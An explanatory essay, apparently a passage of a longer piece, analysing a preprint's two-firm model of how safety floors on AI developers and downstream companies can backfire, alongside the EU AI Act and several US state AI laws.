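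The preprint also assumes that D can replace any safety work that G leaves out, although real downstream companies struggle to find inherited flaws. This difficulty can make backfiring worse. If D's safety work costs four times as much as G's, G does most of the work and can therefore withdraw more of it, and the largest fall in safety under the preprint's formulas is 39%.

The effect would disappear only for hazards that D can't fix at all. If the floor covered such a hazard, D could not sell the product until G had fixed it, so G would have to do the work or lose its revenue. But if the regulator's test combined many hazards into one score, D could reach the required score by doing whatever work it found easiest, while G neglected the flaws that only G could fix.

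D may also undo G's safety work. In the model D can only add safety, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that fine-tuning a model for performance can weaken its safeguards, especially when the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They call this a promising subject for further analysis. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, warns in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025) that downstream companies can disable built-in safety features. This weakens the case for regulating G alone. In the example, a floor of 0.40 on G would normally produce a final safety level of 0.65. If fine-tuning destroyed half of G's safety work, that level would fall to 0.45.

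The assumption that one score can cover every kind of harm is harder to assess. Even one kind can be difficult to score. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. The proofs of incompatibility they cite include one by Kleinberg and two co-authors. If a regulator can measure only some kinds of safety, firms may neglect the rest. Floors would then also be less useful as a commitment device, because each firm needs to know that the other will really do the safety work.

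### Assumptions about enforcement and the market

The model's penalties are strict enough that every firm meets the safety floors. Real enforcement is less consistent, but the payoffs in the March preprint suggest that this doesn't make backfiring less likely, even though G can't rely on D to comply.

Suppose a regulator enforces a floor of 0.49 on half of all downstream products, and G must build its model without knowing which half. D brings a product to 0.49 if it expects enforcement, and otherwise adds its usual 0.25. G does best by cutting its work from 0.25 to 0.125. Half the products then reach 0.49 and the other half only 0.375, for an average of 0.43, compared with 0.49 under full enforcement and 0.50 with no floor. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight. In this example, the half-enforced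 rule lowers the average even if everyone knows how limited the enforcement is.

The same arithmetic applies when G sells one base model into two markets of equal size and only one has a floor. The floor can then make products in the other market less safe, a problem that can't arise with a single downstream firm. If the floor is 0.60, which is above the unregulated level and so not weak, G still cuts its work to 0.125. Products in the regulated market improve from 0.50 to 0.60, but products in the other market fall to 0.375. A strict rule for medical software, for example, could make legal software less safe. G could avoid this by maintaining a safer version of the model for the unregulated market, if that were cheap enough.

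Laufer and colleagues suggest that future work examine how competition between downstream firms would change their results, and whether regulators should set one floor for every domain or a different floor for each. With several general-purpose developers, some might specialise in customers who cared about safety and leave the rest to their rivals. They also ask how large the backfiring region is in general, since their theorem proves only that it exists.

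They also leave open how G charges its customers. With several downstream firms, G might take a constant share of revenue from each or charge a fixed price. This matters because a developer whose fees didn't depend on safety would have no safety work to withdraw.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, build a model closer to how AI companies charge. One provider charges a fee for each unit of data used in fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished model. Two competing firms then decide how much data to fine-tune on, which determines the quality of their products, and set their own prices. Qian and colleagues study consumer surplus, the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay, and don't include safety.

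They found that policies that increase price competition between downstream firms help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. More price competition lowers prices, but it also lowers the return on quality, so the firms buy less fine-tuning and their products get worse. Computing subsidies help only when these costs are low. Policies that increase competition on quality always help consumers, though they move profit from the downstream firms to the provider.

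The provider can't free-ride on quality in this model because the quality of its base model is fixed, so the results don't test the backfiring theorem. They do support Laufer's more general point that a policy aimed at one part of the supply chain can have unwanted effects through the incentives of other firms. The results come from a model with competition and realistic fees, which Laufer's model lacks.

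### The best-placed company

A principle of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, assigns responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein consider it a useful start but show that it can be hard to apply. If a chatbot gives someone false medical information, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it.

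The cheapest-avoider principle fits the two-firm model better than Laufer suggests when he criticizes the search for a best-placed company. Sharing the work costs less than leaving it all to one firm, so each firm is the cheapest avoider of part of the harm. If D's costs were four times G's, G should do four-fifths of the work. A regulator would need to know the firms' relative costs to set a sensible floor for each. It would be a mistake to give the whole duty to the firm with lower costs and assume that the other will carry on as before.

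Curl and Rozenshtein also argue that rules further up the supply chain are blunter. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help someone develop a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the company that deploys it usually knows more about who is using it and why than its developer does. Downstream rules can be more precise, but they may fall on companies without the resources to comply. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that it may be appropriate to make every company in the chain liable for the full harm, so that none could escape responsibility by blaming another.

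### Laws that cover both layers

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and companies that build AI applications. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable. The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The EU postponed both sets of high-risk rules in an amendment. The Council gave it final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

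For high-risk uses, the EU is therefore moving from a rule mainly on G to rules on both firms. The model predicts no backfiring in the first stage. In the second, a modest downstream floor could backfire unless the duties on providers already require at least as much safety work as they do now. Nobody yet knows whether the duties require that much, as the Commission hasn't requested technical standards for general-purpose models and points providers to a code of practice instead. Most of the standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished. The delay gives researchers until December 2027 to record how much safety work developers do before the downstream rules take effect.

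Laufer and colleagues also mention Colorado's AI Act of 2024, but Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the state never implemented the old law and that its replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing.

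In *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, 葉 (2026) describes how the new law divides duties between developers and deployers. Developers must tell the companies that deploy their systems about intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data. Deployers must notify people that such a system is in use. If the outcome is bad for someone, the deployer must explain it within 30 days and offer a meaningful human review.

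Few of these duties set a minimum level of safety, so the model applies to them only loosely. Requiring developers to share information mostly makes safety work cheaper for the firms that receive the information. If D's cost coefficient fell from 1 to 0.8 in the example, D would add 0.31 instead of 0.25 and the product would reach 0.56, without G reducing its effort. The duty to offer human review carries more risk of free-riding, because a developer might test its system less thoroughly if it expected the deployer's reviewers to catch the mistakes.

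Colorado's liability rule should limit that temptation. In state discrimination cases, developers and deployers share liability in proportion to their fault, although a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. But the "developer" in this law may not be G. A company that builds hiring software on someone else's general-purpose model could be the developer, and the employer the deployer. The company that trained the base model would then be a third firm, perhaps with no duties under the law.

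Enforcement is also likely to be selective at first. Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind the office and gives businesses nothing to plan around. In the example above, a weak floor did the most damage when enforcement was uncertain.

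### Laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage severe risks. AI Law Tracker lists New York's RAISE Act as enacted and effective from 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor has signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

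These laws are the closest real examples of a floor on G alone, which never backfires in the model.

Ebers objected to the approach of New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, and to withhold a model if they couldn't. Writing for the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry group's policy site, Ebers argued that developers can't anticipate everything other companies and users will do with a model, and that those companies are better placed to judge risks in their own settings.

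This is a serious objection to relying on the two-firm model, in which G knows exactly how D will respond. A developer that can't foresee a use can't choose the right amount of safety work for it, however strict its floor. But the objection is weaker for dangers that developers can test for in the base model. Ebers partly accepts this, and sees strong arguments for requiring developers to do red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), block clearly unlawful outputs and share information with downstream companies. He would prefer either rules for the whole value chain or no prescriptive rules until the risks are clearer. The first option is close to Laufer's recommendation, although Ebers was arguing against a rule on developers and Laufer mostly warns against rules on everyone else.

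Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, defends weak laws, by which he means light-touch ones, for reasons the model does not include. He wants a strong international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He thinks that, in the meantime, safety tests, incident reports and whistleblower protection could reveal dangerous behaviour and give governments the information they would need to enforce stricter rules later. Most of the laws he has in mind apply to developers or chip exports, so the backfiring theorem gives no reason to oppose them.

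Dickens is less sure that modest laws lead to strict ones. Modest laws might instead convince politicians that they have done enough. The best evidence he found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and its results were mixed. This is weak evidence for either effect on legislatures.

He also expects little direct benefit from making companies publish safety frameworks, since most frontier developers already do so. The model gives the same result if that is the only rule, but not if other governments also regulate downstream firms. A developer that sells in California and Colorado faces both states' laws at once, even though nobody designed them to work together. In the safety-only game with a fixed revenue split, a floor that holds G to its current level of safety work has no effect by itself, but it prevents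 a weak floor on D from backfiring. Dickens expects companies to drop their frameworks when they become inconvenient. A law that stopped them could therefore be more useful than it looks, if it required the safety work itself and not just a published document.

### Finding out whether a floor is weak

A researcher applying the paper's model to any of these laws would first need to know how safe products would be without that law. Company policies are a poor guide, because a firm may do more or less than it has written down. Testing base models and finished products for the same hazards, before and after a downstream rule takes effect, would give better evidence. The tests on base models matter most, because if developers were leaving safety work to their customers, finished products could pass every inspection while the base models became less safe.

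The answer can also change while the law stays the same. A floor of 0.80 on D is strong in the original example and raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.80. If safety work then became half as expensive for both firms, an unregulated product would reach 1.00. The same floor would now be weak, and G would do better by leaving the work to D, so the product would stay at 0.80. An inspector would see no decline, because safety would have failed to rise rather than fallen. To detect the loss, a researcher would need to compare the product with similar ones that the rule didn't cover, preferably built on a different base model, since G's cuts would affect every product built on G's model.
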